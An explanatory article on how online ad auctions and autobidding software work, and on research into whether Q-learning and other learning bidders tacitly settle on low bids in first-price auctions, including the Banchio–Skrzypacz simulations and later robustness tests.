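# Tacit coordination among automated bidding agents in online ad auctions

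## How ad auctions work and how software bids in them

Publishers and platforms sell most online advertising through auctions, one ad space at a time, and software places the bids. Advertisers never see the individual auctions. Because the same programs bid against each other repeatedly, economists and computer scientists have asked whether they could all end up bidding low without any agreement among the firms behind them. This is called tacit coordination, or tacit collusion.

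American digital advertising brought in $294.6 billion in 2025, according to WrittenlyHub's *US Digital Advertising Hits a Record $294.6B, With Creators at the Center* (2026), which summarises PwC's annual count for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. Programmatic sales, in which software handles both the buying and the selling, grew by 20.5% in a year to $162.4 billion.

### From page load to payment

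When someone opens an article on a newspaper's website, the newspaper is the publisher, the party with ad space to sell. As the page loads, the publisher's ad server offers the space to an ad exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. Each auction sells a single impression, which is one showing of one ad to one reader.

In the process described in Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for firms that write bidding software, Google's exchange sends each bidder a bid request that describes the impression. The bidder's program works out a price and sends back its bid and the ad it would show. The highest bid wins, and that ad goes on the page. Bids have to arrive within milliseconds, so people can't make decisions about individual impressions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) cites a count of about 24 billion impressions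 a day for Google's display network alone.

Few advertisers run such a program themselves. Google's *Authorized Buyers overview* lists the usual buyers on the exchange: ad networks, which collect space from publishers and resell it; trading desks, the buying arms of the big agency groups; and demand-side platforms. A demand-side platform is a company whose software bids on exchanges for many advertisers.

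An impression can go through more than one auction. Google's *Bring more bids to the auction with Open Bidding* describes how outside exchanges send their highest bids to Google's Ad Manager, which compares them with one another and with the campaigns the publisher has already booked. The advertiser's payment then passes through the demand-side platform and the exchange, which each keep a share, before reaching the publisher. Fewer firms are involved on search engines and social networks, where the platform owns the page, runs the auction and often supplies the bidding software.

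### How the auction sets the price

Suppose advertisers A, B and C bid $10, $6 and $3 for one impression. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so A pays $10. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, so A pays $6. The seller can also set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. With a reserve of $8, A would pay $8 in the second-price auction, because the reserve is higher than B's bid.

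The two rules call for different bids. If the impression is worth exactly $10 to A, then under the second-price rule A can do no better than bid $10, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Economists call such an auction truthful. Under the first-price rule, a bid of $10 leaves A with no profit. A would do better to bid a little over $6, but it doesn't know what B will bid. Bid shading means guessing how far below the impression's value to bid. According to PPC Land's *Real time bidding*, demand-side platforms added it to their software after display advertising moved to first-price auctions in 2018 and 2019.

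A search results page has several ad slots for sale at once. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second 80, and the same three advertisers bid $10, $6 and $3 per click. In a generalized second-price auction, each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. A wins the top slot and pays $6 a click, or $600 in total. B wins the second slot and pays $3 a click, or $240 in total. C gets nothing.

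A VCG auction, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, gives the slots to the same advertisers but charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Without A, B would get 100 clicks worth $600 and C would get 80 clicks worth $240, a total of $840. With A in the auction, B gets 80 clicks worth $480 and C gets none, so A pays the difference of $360, or $3.60 a click. B's presence affects only C, who would otherwise get clicks worth $240, so B pays $240. With a single slot for sale, the VCG rule and the second-price rule give the same price.

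The VCG auction is truthful, but the generalized second-price auction is not. If a click is worth $10 to A, the top slot earns it $1,000 less $600, a profit of $400. If A bid $5 instead, it would drop to the second slot, pay C's bid of $3 a click and earn $800 less $240, a profit of $560. Bids below value are therefore ordinary in some formats and are not, on their own, evidence of coordination.

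### What the advertiser tells the software

An autobidder is software that bids in each auction for an advertiser, who sets only a goal, a budget or a return target. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, give the basic model. The advertiser faces a long series of auctions, and in each one the impression has a value v that machine-learning models predict. If a shop earns $50 on a sale and one impression in a hundred leads to a sale, v is 50 cents. Write x for whether the autobidder wins (1 or 0) and p for what it pays. The autobidder then has to choose its bids so as to

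maximise Σ (x·v − λ·p), subject to Σ p ≤ B and Σ x·v ≥ τ · Σ p.

B is the budget, and τ is the return-on-spend target, the minimum value the advertiser requires per unit of money spent. If τ = 4, each dollar must bring in at least $4 of value on average. λ is the weight on cost. With λ = 1, the autobidder maximises profit, as bidders do in textbook auction theory. With λ = 0, it maximises value alone, and cost matters only through the two constraints.

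Commercial products are special cases of this problem. The oldest bids for as many clicks as possible on a list of keywords within a daily budget. "Target cost per acquisition" bids for the most sales or sign-ups at an average cost no higher than a stated figure, and "target return on ad spend" also accounts for the value of each sale.

The weight on cost changes what the software buys. If one impression is worth $10 and costs $2, and another is worth $6 and costs $9, a profit maximiser buys only the first. A value maximiser with a return target of 1 and enough budget buys both, even though the second costs more than it is worth, because $16 of value for $11 of spending still meets the target.

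Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, offer several reasons why an advertiser would want bidding software to pursue a target rather than maximise profit. Firms often fix an advertising budget first and then look for the most reach it will buy. Nobody can say precisely what a click is worth in dollars. An advertiser can also check afterwards whether the software met its target, but checking whether it maximised profit would require guessing how other bids would have turned out. Bichler and colleagues add that an agent with someone else's money may want to spend as much of it as possible, so advertisers cap the budget and compare demand-side platforms by the return they achieve.

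### Who supplies the autobidder

The ad platform often sets the bids itself. Google's Smart Bidding sets a separate bid for every auction, using signals such as the searcher's device, location, time of day and exact query. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports that more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, based on internal data from March and April 2021. Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding* repeats the figure without a date. The current share could well be higher. In 2025 Google promoted a mode that treats the return target flexibly to find new traffic, and reported 19% more conversions on average in the campaigns that used it.

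Meta's equivalent, Advantage+, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $60.8 billion for that quarter, so Advantage+ accounted for roughly 30% of it. This is an imperfect measure of automated bidding because Advantage+ also chooses audiences and placements. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar service at Alibaba in China, which runs separate types of agent for advertisers who want clicks, purchases or items added to shopping carts.

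On exchanges, agency trading desks and independent demand-side platforms bid as well. Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of spending on digital display ads in 2022 went through real-time bidding. Neither that share nor the programmatic total for 2025 separates the platforms' own bidding tools from those of agencies and independents. These categories also overlap, because an agency's software can adjust the targets of a Smart Bidding campaign while Google's software sets the actual bids. The supplier matters because a platform that writes the bidding software also collects the payments, and an agency may hold the accounts of two rivals.

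### What counts as a low bid

Judging whether bids are low requires a benchmark. Game theory provides one in the Nash equilibrium, a set of bids, one for each bidder, such that no bidder can do better by changing only its own. If two advertisers each value an impression at $10 and compete once in a first-price auction, with ties settled by a coin toss, bids of $2 each are not an equilibrium, because either advertiser could bid $2.01 and win for certain. They have the same incentive to outbid each other at $3 and at $9. It disappears only when both bids are within a cent or two of $10, where the bidders earn almost nothing.

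The competitive benchmark is the bids and revenue expected if each bidder played its best reply in a single auction. In this example it is about $10. It falls when bidders do not know each other's values. If two profit-maximising bidders each have a value drawn at random between $0 and $10, each bids half its value in the equilibrium of a first-price auction. An advertiser with a value of $8 who bids $4 is therefore bidding competitively. The seller earns $3.33 on average, and would earn the same in a second-price auction, an example of revenue equivalence.

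The benchmark depends on what the software is designed to maximise. Bichler and colleagues show that revenue equivalence fails when bidders maximise return on investment instead of profit. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even simple autobidders can behave chaotically and never settle at an equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria are also uncompetitive. In a second-price auction between the same two advertisers, one could bid $10 and the other nothing. The loser would have to pay $10 to win, so it has no reason to raise its bid, and the seller receives nothing. For second-price auctions the sensible benchmark is truthful bidding, which is a best response whatever the others bid.

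Bid suppression means bidding below the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause. In explicit collusion, advertisers or their agents agree to hold bids down. In tacit coordination, the bidders' mutual adaptation keeps bids down without agreement or communication. Bids can also fall below the benchmark because an algorithm has not finished learning or underestimates what a click is worth, and in those cases no bidder's low bid depends on another's. Weak demand and tight budgets, by contrast, lower the benchmark itself. An outsider will struggle to tell these situations apart because advertisers keep their values private. Bichler and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from field data alone whether bids are in equilibrium.

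### Why repetition can keep bids low

Suppose the two advertisers compete in repeated first-price auctions and each sees the other's bids. Each bids $2 as long as the other has done so, but after any higher bid goes back permanently to bidding about $10. While both bid $2, each wins half of the auctions at a profit of $8, for an average of $4 per auction. An advertiser that bids $2.01 instead earns almost $8 in that auction but close to nothing in every later one.

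Whether cheating pays depends on how patient the bidders are. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar earned in the next auction. Keeping to the low bid is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 8. The low bids therefore hold when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ must be at least one half. The level of the low bid doesn't affect this condition, so 50 cents would be just as stable as $2. More bidders raise the threshold. With n bidders the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so ten bidders would need a δ of at least 0.9. That is easy to meet in a market where the next auction may be a fraction of a second away.

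The threat is credible because high bids are an equilibrium of the single auction. Once a rival has gone back to $10, no bid earns a profit, and matching the rival costs nothing. The punishment can also be temporary. Two rounds of high bids followed by a return to $2 are enough to deter cheating if δ is above about 0.62, because the cheater gains $4 once and then loses $4 in each of the next two rounds.

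The arrangement is harder to sustain in real ad markets than in the example. Each bidder has to notice when the other cheats, but in some auctions a loser learns only that it lost. Under the coin toss, an honest bidder loses half the time and has a 1 in 32 chance of losing any given five rounds in a row, so a bidder that reacts to losing streaks may start a price war when no one has cheated. Rivals and values also change from one impression to the next. More fundamentally, the argument shows only that low bids can last. Bidding $10 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theory doesn't explain how two programs would get from there to $2.

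The worry that learning software might coordinate without being told to began with simulations of sellers. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors made pricing programs compete using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run payoff. According to Bichler and colleagues' summary, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they sustained these higher prices through a period of punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices.

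### Who gains and who loses

When advertisers coordinate in an ad auction, publishers and platforms lose money, whereas coordination among sellers raises prices for their customers. In the two-bidder example, the seller's receipts drop from about $10 an impression to $2, and the advertisers keep the other $8. If an exchange takes a percentage of each sale, the publisher bears most of the loss. A search engine that sells space on its own pages bears all of it. Bichler and colleagues think exchanges could lose billions of dollars if first-price auctions produced low bids of this kind.

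Sellers can also gain at advertisers' expense. Suppose A's software always bids its true value of $10 in a second-price auction, and B bids $6. A seller that has worked out A's value from past auctions can set a reserve price of $9.90, which raises A's payment by $3.90 even though B still bids $6. An advertiser who sets a budget and a target and sees only totals may notice only that clicks have become more expensive. Advertisers complained that the price floors sellers added to second-price auctions were opaque, and Bichler and colleagues report concerns at the time that sellers were manipulating them.

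## Why simple Q-learning bidders settle on low bids in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) opened the question of how two programs might arrive at low bids in ad auctions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, they had two copies of a simple learning program bid against each other in a million successive auctions. The programs ended up bidding competitively in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they settled, on average, at about a quarter of the competitive bid.

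### The update rule

Both programs used Q-learning, the method behind the pricing simulations of Calvano and co-authors. A Q-learning bidder keeps a list with one number, Q(b), for every bid b that it can make. The number estimates the total profit, now and later, from bidding b in this auction and making the best-looking bid in every later one. After each auction the program revises the number for the bid it has just made:

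new Q(b) = (1 − α) · old Q(b) + α · [r + γ · max Q]

Here r is the profit from the auction and max Q is the highest number on the list. The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ plays the same role as δ in the repeated game. The update leaves every other number on the list unchanged.

The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking a bid at random. Without exploration, it might never detect that another bid had become more profitable.

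Banchio and Skrzypacz used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. With these values, if two bidders who each value an impression at 1 both keep bidding 0.30, each wins half the auctions at a profit of 0.70. That averages 0.35 per auction and is worth 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35 in the long run. One program's list might then have 35 for a bid of 0.30 and 34.90 for a bid of 0.35.

- It bids 0.30 and wins. Q(0.30) becomes 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × (0.70 + 0.99 × 35) = 35.02.
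- It bids 0.30 again and loses, so r is 0. Q(0.30) falls back to 35.00.
- It explores with 0.35 and wins for certain, at a profit of 0.65. Q(0.35) becomes 0.95 × 34.90 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35) = 34.92.

After about six such experiments, Q(0.35) passes 35, and 0.35 becomes the program's usual bid. The list does not record the rival's past bids, so the program could not follow a strategy such as "bid high if the other bidder cheated last time".

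### Two bidders, a million auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders a value of 1 and 19 possible bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run, and counted a run as settled if neither bidder's preferred bid changed in the last 1,000 auctions. Nearly all runs settled. The seller's average revenue per auction was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format.

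The competitive benchmark is almost the same in both auction formats. In the second-price auction, the only equilibrium on this grid is for both bidders to bid 0.95, and in the first-price auction both bid either 0.95 or 0.90. At an average price of 0.24, each first-price bidder made about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 if both had bid 0.95. All second-price runs ended at the same point, while first-price runs ended at many different bids, though the two programs always matched each other within a run.

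Repeated-game theory would not have predicted that simple Q-learning bidders settle on low bids in first-price auctions. On a grid of 19 bids, two bidders who can see each other's bids can keep them at the minimum if their discount factor is above roughly 0.49 in a first-price auction or 0.51 in a second-price auction, so the two formats should be about equally easy to collude in. If the bidders take turns winning instead, the thresholds are 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.03 in the second-price auction, so collusion should be much easier in the second-price auction. Programs that keep no history should not be able to sustain either scheme.

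The programs may have settled on low bids because they stopped experimenting too early. In the main runs, ε started at 0.025 and shrank quickly, so each program made only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, or six or seven for each bid level. Most of the searching came from the starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set higher than any bid could earn, so that a program had to try each bid and lower its estimate before settling. To check whether more experimentation would change the result, they also ran 100 million auctions with ε fixed at 0.001. The second-price bidders still spent most of their time at 0.95. The first-price bidders still bid far lower, but they now moved among several pairs of low bids instead of staying at one.

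### Four explanations

The first candidate was simplicity. A second-price auction has a dominant strategy, a bid that is at least as good as any other whatever the rival does, and a first-price auction has none. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz built a family of auctions with a parameter between 1 and 2. A value of 1 gives the first-price auction and 2 the second-price auction, and at 1.5 the winner pays the average of the two bids. Only the auction at 2 has a dominant strategy, so if dominance were the cause, competitive bidding should disappear as soon as the parameter drops below 2. In fact the programs always bid competitively when it was close to 2, and did so less and less often as it fell towards 1. (One sentence in the paper describes this the wrong way round. The formal result and the two end points settle the direction.)

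The formats also differ in how many experiments increase a program's profit. If both programs bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid doubles that. In a first-price auction, a bid of 0.80 wins but earns only 0.20, so random experiments often make raising the bid look unprofitable. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed this difference by letting the programs explore only the bids immediately above and below their current one, which leaves one profitable experiment out of two in either format, but the results barely changed.

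When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at 0.40, with ten times as much exploration as before, the second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and the first-price bids stayed low. This suggests that second-price bidders would not stay low even if they reached low bids.

That left the incentive to win by as little as possible. A first-price winner gains by lowering its bid to one step above the rival's, while a second-price winner pays the same whatever it bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial version of this incentive to both formats by making the programs, early on, often choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the best one. Bids then tended to end up below the competitive level in second-price auctions too. This is the least decisive of the four tests, because a program built to favour low bids can be expected to make some. It shows that a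 bias toward low bids is enough to produce the effect, but the case that the incentive explains the original result rests largely on the failure of the other three explanations. Banchio and Skrzypacz call the evidence "highly suggestive".

### How the bids come back down

Suppose programs A and B both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. A eventually finds by experimenting that 0.35 earns more, and switches to it. B now loses every time, and its estimate for 0.30 sinks until it falls below the estimate for some other bid. B then stops bidding 0.30 and no longer updates its estimate for that bid.

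B starts to search. If B bids below 0.35, it loses again. If it bids above 0.35, it wins, but then A loses and starts to search. The search can pause only when both bid the same amount, such as 0.35, and each wins half the auctions.

The pause doesn't last either. Each program now earns 0.325 an auction instead of 0.35, and its estimate for bidding 0.35 drifts down towards 32.5. A's estimate for bidding 0.30 still dates largely from when both programs bid 0.30, and A returns to that bid once its estimate for 0.35 drops lower. B tries other bids in the same way as its own estimates change. When both reach 0.30 at about the same time, each earns 0.35 an auction again, without either having punished or rewarded the other.

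The one-step incentive affects how high the bids are when they meet. Suppose A wins with 0.60 while B bids 0.30. In a first-price auction, A earns 0.40 but would earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35, so it lowers its bid towards B's. In a second-price auction, A earns 0.70 with any bid above 0.30, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and B has to rise to A's level for the bids to meet. Likewise, at the top of the range, suppose both bid 0.95 and B tries 0.50. A gains by dropping to 0.55 in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction it can stay at 0.95 and pay 0.50.

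The programs would do best if both bid 0.05, but they seldom settle on that bid. While both are still bidding more or less at random, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so its estimated value falls sharply before they can coordinate on it. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding bids between −0.30 and 0, which can never win. A bid of 0.05 then beat a random rival almost 30% of the time, and the programs settled on the lowest bids more often.

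### Telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price rule in 2019, it also began to tell buyers the minimum bid that would have won, as Banchio and Skrzypacz note. With that figure a program can work out what every bid on its list would have earned. It can then update the whole list after each auction, which economists call synchronous updating:

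new Q(b) = (1 − α) · old Q(b) + α · [R(b) + γ · max Q], for every b,

where R(b) is the profit that b would have made against the rival's actual bid.

When A and B have both moved to 0.35, the old rule leaves the estimate for 0.30 at a value learned in more profitable auctions. With synchronous updating, each program also takes into account what the other bids would have earned. A bid of 0.30 would have lost and earned nothing, so its estimate falls with every auction and the programs stop returning to it. A bid of 0.40 would have won for certain, so its estimate rises. In 500 runs with synchronous updating, bids climbed one step at a time to the competitive level, occasionally slipping when the programs experimented and then climbing again. In the first version of their paper, Banchio and Skrzypacz explain that bidding stuck at 0.90 rather than 0.95 because of the coarse grid.

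Google's policy fits this result but does not test it, since the simulation shows only what happens if bidding software uses the figure in this particular way. Banchio and Skrzypacz also raise the opposite possibility, that software that remembers recent auctions could use the disclosure to monitor its rivals and perhaps learn to take turns winning. Buyers can also use the figure to avoid bidding more than they need to. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) describes how a demand-side platform estimates the minimum winning price and lowers its bids towards that estimate. Disclosure can therefore lower the bids of advertisers who were overpaying and raise bids that had been suppressed.

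The competing bid reported to the loser also has to be true. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) models a seller that reports the higher of the real competing bid and an invented one. If B loses to a bid of 0.35 and the seller reports 0.60, B's software will wrongly calculate that 0.40 would have lost.

### Reserve prices, a third bidder and outside competition

A reserve price of 0.20 cut off the first-price outcomes below 0.20 and left the rest mostly unchanged. Bids under the reserve can never win, so, like the negative bids in the earlier test, they help the programs find the lowest bid that can win. A seller facing such bidders would need a reserve above the level at which they settle, which requires some idea of what the impression is worth to them.

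Adding a third Q-learning bidder made low bids less common, and some runs ended with bids of 0.95. When Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, those competitive runs disappeared, although bids were still higher on average than with two bidders. The direction of this effect agrees with the theory, in which bidders must be more patient to keep bids low when there are more of them.

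They also added an outside bid drawn at random between 0 and 1, to represent the varied bidders in a real auction. Two bidders colluding perfectly against it would each bid 0.50. The programs mostly settled at 0.60 or 0.65, which removes much of the gain from coordination but is still well below 0.95. Bids in first-price auctions also stayed low when one bidder's value was 1 and the other's was 0.83. However, each bidder's value stayed the same from one auction to the next, whereas in real ad auctions values change with every reader.

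### Why the two programs make the same mistake

With 19 possible bids for each bidder, the simulated system is too complicated to analyse exactly. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) works out the mathematics for a game with two actions. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it. Investments grow by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share the proceeds equally. With g = 1.8, both get $3.60 if both invest and $2 if both keep. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping therefore earns a player 20 cents more, whatever the other does. Q-learning programs nevertheless spent most of their time investing, which corresponds to bidding low, with short spells of keeping.

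This happens because the programs learn about their two actions at very different speeds. With ε = 0.1, a program that currently prefers to invest updates its estimate for investing in 95% of rounds and its estimate for keeping in 5%. Eventually one program learns from its random trials that keeping pays more, and it switches. The other then does badly by investing and soon switches too. Both now earn $2, and their estimates for keeping drop fast. Because they seldom invest, their estimates for investing hardly change and still reflect the rounds that paid $3.60. So both go back to investing at nearly the same time, before either has much experience of investing alone.

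The two Q-learning programs experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both programs' actions, so their estimation errors rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. A single Q-learner would correct its errors if its rival never changed its action.

Breaking the link takes a lot of exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the programs always end up keeping their money if ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8, two choices in three would have to be random, while most studies use 10% or less. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The proof assumes that both programs start with identical estimates, and it replaces their uneven learning with a smooth average path. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) objects that such a path cannot explain the irregular cycles that appear in simulations. A proof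 by Dolgopolov, cited by Conjeaud (2023) in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, seems to point the opposite way. It shows that as ε shrinks to zero, such learners in a prisoner's dilemma spend almost all of the very long run in mutual defection, the equivalent of competitive bidding. That result describes a limit, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's learners keep exploring at a fixed rate.

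Second-price auctions can also produce coupling when the software decides more than how much to bid. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers and three search keywords: each advertiser's own brand name and a neutral term. The programs chose which keywords to enter and always bid their true value. Entering all three is a dominant strategy, and more than half of the runs ended with both programs doing so. In 18 of 50 runs, though, each program learned not to bid on the other advertiser's brand name, which raised each advertiser's expected profit from 0.30 to 0.60 a round.

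The remedy is the same as in the first-price auction. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its actions at the same speed will learn a dominant strategy if one exists, as long as its rivals keep trying all of their actions. The seller can make this possible without publishing every bid. In the earlier VCG example, where A, B and C bid $10, $6 and $3 a click, C needs only the two higher bids to work out that a bid between $6 and $10 would have won the second slot for $480, and a bid above $10 the top slot for $680.

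### Whether to call it collusion

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for something more deliberate. Harrington's 2018 definition, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a related distinction between "genuine" collusion, which relies on such strategies, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms fail to find profitable undercutting. By either definition, the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz are not genuinely colluding, because without memory they cannot punish a rival for departing.

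The pricing programs of Calvano and co-authors did have a memory of the last prices, and for years they were the standard example of learned punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated that experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then froze them to examine what they had learned. When they forced a one-period price cut, they saw the apparent punishment and recovery that Calvano's team had reported. But the same thing happened in 960 pairs when they forced a price increase, which no cartel would want to punish. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, yet the best possible deviation plan, which the programs had never tried, would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. When the researchers matched programs from separate runs, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

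The audit covers only one model of demand and a small grid of prices, so other learners may still acquire real threats. But it removes the best-known evidence that simple Q-learners acquire them. It also brings the pricing results closer to Banchio and Mantegazza's account, in which profits stay high because neither program gathers the evidence that would lead it to act differently.

Banchio and Mantegazza still call the outcome collusion. They argue that an observer could not distinguish it from a market in which firms with imperfect information about each other sustain high profits by punishment. That is a good reason for a seller or a regulator to care about the outcome, but it does not show that the low bids and the punishment-backed profits have the same cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Better feedback breaks up coupled errors but could help bidders who do use threats.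 Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, wants the word used more narrowly and argues that an outcome is not collusion if every player but one is making its best reply. That exception does not cover the simulated auctions, because when both programs bid 0.30, either could earn more in that auction by bidding 0.35. The programs' low bids depend on each other and involve no agreement, so "tacit coordination" describes them accurately even if "collusion" does not.

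In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue that high prices emerge only if designers choose their algorithms' parameters jointly, which would be explicit collusion. Conjeaud's model gives a reason to doubt this. Two owners independently choose how much their Q-learners explore, each considering only its own profit, in a class of games that includes first-price auctions. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would under competition. Each owner has a reason to explore more than its rival, because the faster learner can exploit the slower one for a while. In Conjeaud's simulations of pricing and the prisoner's dilemma, this reduces the joint gain but doesn't eliminate it. However, the owners in this model can adjust only the rate of exploration and cannot switch to software that updates every bid at once.

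## Whether the low bids survive other algorithms and real auctions

In the 2022 simulations, two copies of one program, with the same settings, competed for an impression whose value never changed. Real advertisers use software from different suppliers, and each new reader is worth a different amount to them. In a December 2024 preprint, Bichler and colleagues tried other settings, other algorithms and changing values. The low bids disappeared in most of these tests.

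### Other settings and other algorithms

They first rebuilt the original two-bidder first-price auction and ran it 100 times, with 500,000 auctions per run. With Banchio and Skrzypacz's settings, the two Q-learners again settled on low bids.

That result depended heavily on the starting estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz started every estimate at 100. When Bichler and colleagues started them at zero and fixed exploration at 2.5%, the bidders converged to the competitive equilibrium of 0.90 to 0.95. With the same fixed exploration but high starting estimates, bids cycled and kept returning to low levels, so the extra exploration cannot explain the change.

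Bichler and colleagues suggest that high starting estimates contain a hidden preference for low bids, and the update rule shows how that could work. Suppose every estimate starts at 100. A program that wins with a bid of 0.30 earns 0.70 and lowers its estimate for that bid to 99.985. If it wins with 0.90, it earns 0.10 and lowers the estimate to 99.955, almost as far as the 99.95 that follows a loss. If the estimates start at zero, any winning bid moves ahead of all the untried ones, so a high bid can become the favourite. The finding also fits Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, in which the outcome depends on the starting estimates unless the programs explore a great deal.

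Bids also moved closer to the equilibrium when both programs gave less weight to future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.99. Revenue rose when the two Q-learners' settings differed and when more bidders took part.

Next, Bichler and colleagues matched the Q-learners against Exp3, an algorithm that assigns a probability to each bid and uses those probabilities to pick its next bid at random. After each auction, it raises the probability of a profitable bid based on the profit divided by the probability of having made that bid. A profit of 0.65 counts as 13 if the bid had a 5% chance and as 0.68 if it had a 95% chance. This compensates for how rarely Exp3 makes some bids, so on average it learns about all of them at the same speed. Uneven learning speeds caused the coupled errors in Banchio and Mantegazza's model.

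Two Exp3 bidders reached the equilibrium quickly. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder also reached it, though more slowly. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible profit for each bid from its current probability distribution and makes the bid with the highest draw, gave similar results. One advertiser using Q-learning therefore cannot hold prices down on its own.

Two copies of UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried bids, were an exception and behaved much like the original Q-learners. Some Q-learners also kept prices below the equilibrium when they faced UCB1 or a simple algorithm that usually repeats the bid with the best average profit. The preprint's results therefore don't fully support its conclusion that mixed algorithms always converge.

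### Values that change from one auction to the next

For a more realistic test, Bichler and colleagues had each bidder draw a new value in every auction, from 21 levels between 0 and 1. Each bidder ran a separate learner for each level. Three bidders competed in 10 million auctions, so each learner took part in about 476,000. The researchers repeated every case ten times.

Profit-maximising bidders should produce revenue of about 0.496 per auction in a first-price equilibrium on this grid. Exp3 bidders produced 0.497 and Thompson sampling bidders 0.494. Even the Q-learners with the 2022 settings produced 0.506. If the bidders had coordinated on half their equilibrium bids, revenue would have been 0.25.

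Changing values should make it harder for two programs' errors to move together. One bidder's learner for a value of 0.80 meets any particular learner of a given rival in only one auction out of 21. However, this test also added a third bidder, so it can't separate the effect of changing values from that of the extra competitor. Bichler and colleagues avoided two bidders because, on such a coarse grid, two bidders who maximise return on investment would bid the reserve price in equilibrium. In the 2022 simulations, a third bidder reduced the suppression without ending it, so changing values probably accounted for much of the effect in this test.

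### A rival explanation for low revenue

Bichler and colleagues also offer a reason why first-price auctions might earn less even without coordination. In their model, bidding software maximises return on investment, which they define for each impression as (v − p)/p, the profit divided by the price. For an impression worth $8, cutting the price from $4 to $2 raises the profit by only half, from $4 to $6, but triples the return, from 100% to 300%. Such a bidder therefore accepts a lower chance of winning in exchange for a lower price.

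Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and the seller sets a reserve price r of 50 cents. A profit maximiser with a value of $8 bids just over $4. For two bidders who maximise return on investment, Bichler and colleagues derive the equilibrium bid

b(v) = v / (1 + ln(v/r)),

which gives $8/(1 + ln 16), or about $2.12. This is competitive behaviour for software with that goal.

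Bidders who maximise return still bid their true values in a second-price auction, so revenue is the same as with profit maximisers. In a first-price auction, they bid less than profit maximisers at every value above the reserve. Bichler and colleagues prove this in the later journal version of the paper, in *Information Systems Research*, for any smooth distribution of values that is the same for all bidders. Since profit maximisers generate equal revenue in the two formats, the first-price auction must earn less than the second-price auction when bidders maximise return.

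With three bidders, equilibrium revenue was 0.344 in the first-price auction, 31% lower than the 0.502 in the second-price auction. Bidders using the learning algorithms Exp3 (0.350 and 0.486) and Thompson sampling (0.349 and 0.489) came close to these figures. The 2022 Q-learners produced 0.406 in the first-price auction, above the equilibrium, because they had not learned how far to lower their bids. The gap between the two auctions narrows as more bidders compete. It also almost closed, to 0.544 against 0.555, in a version where bidders maximised value per dollar and avoided spending close to a budget limit.

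The weak point of this account is the objective it assumes for bidders. The model adds up the percentage return on each impression, so a 300% return on a one-cent purchase counts as much as one on a ten-dollar purchase. An advertiser who looks at campaign totals would give the larger purchase more weight. The standard autobidder also applies its return target to the campaign average, which can raise its bids. Companies keep their software's objectives confidential, so it is hard to say how much of the market the model describes.

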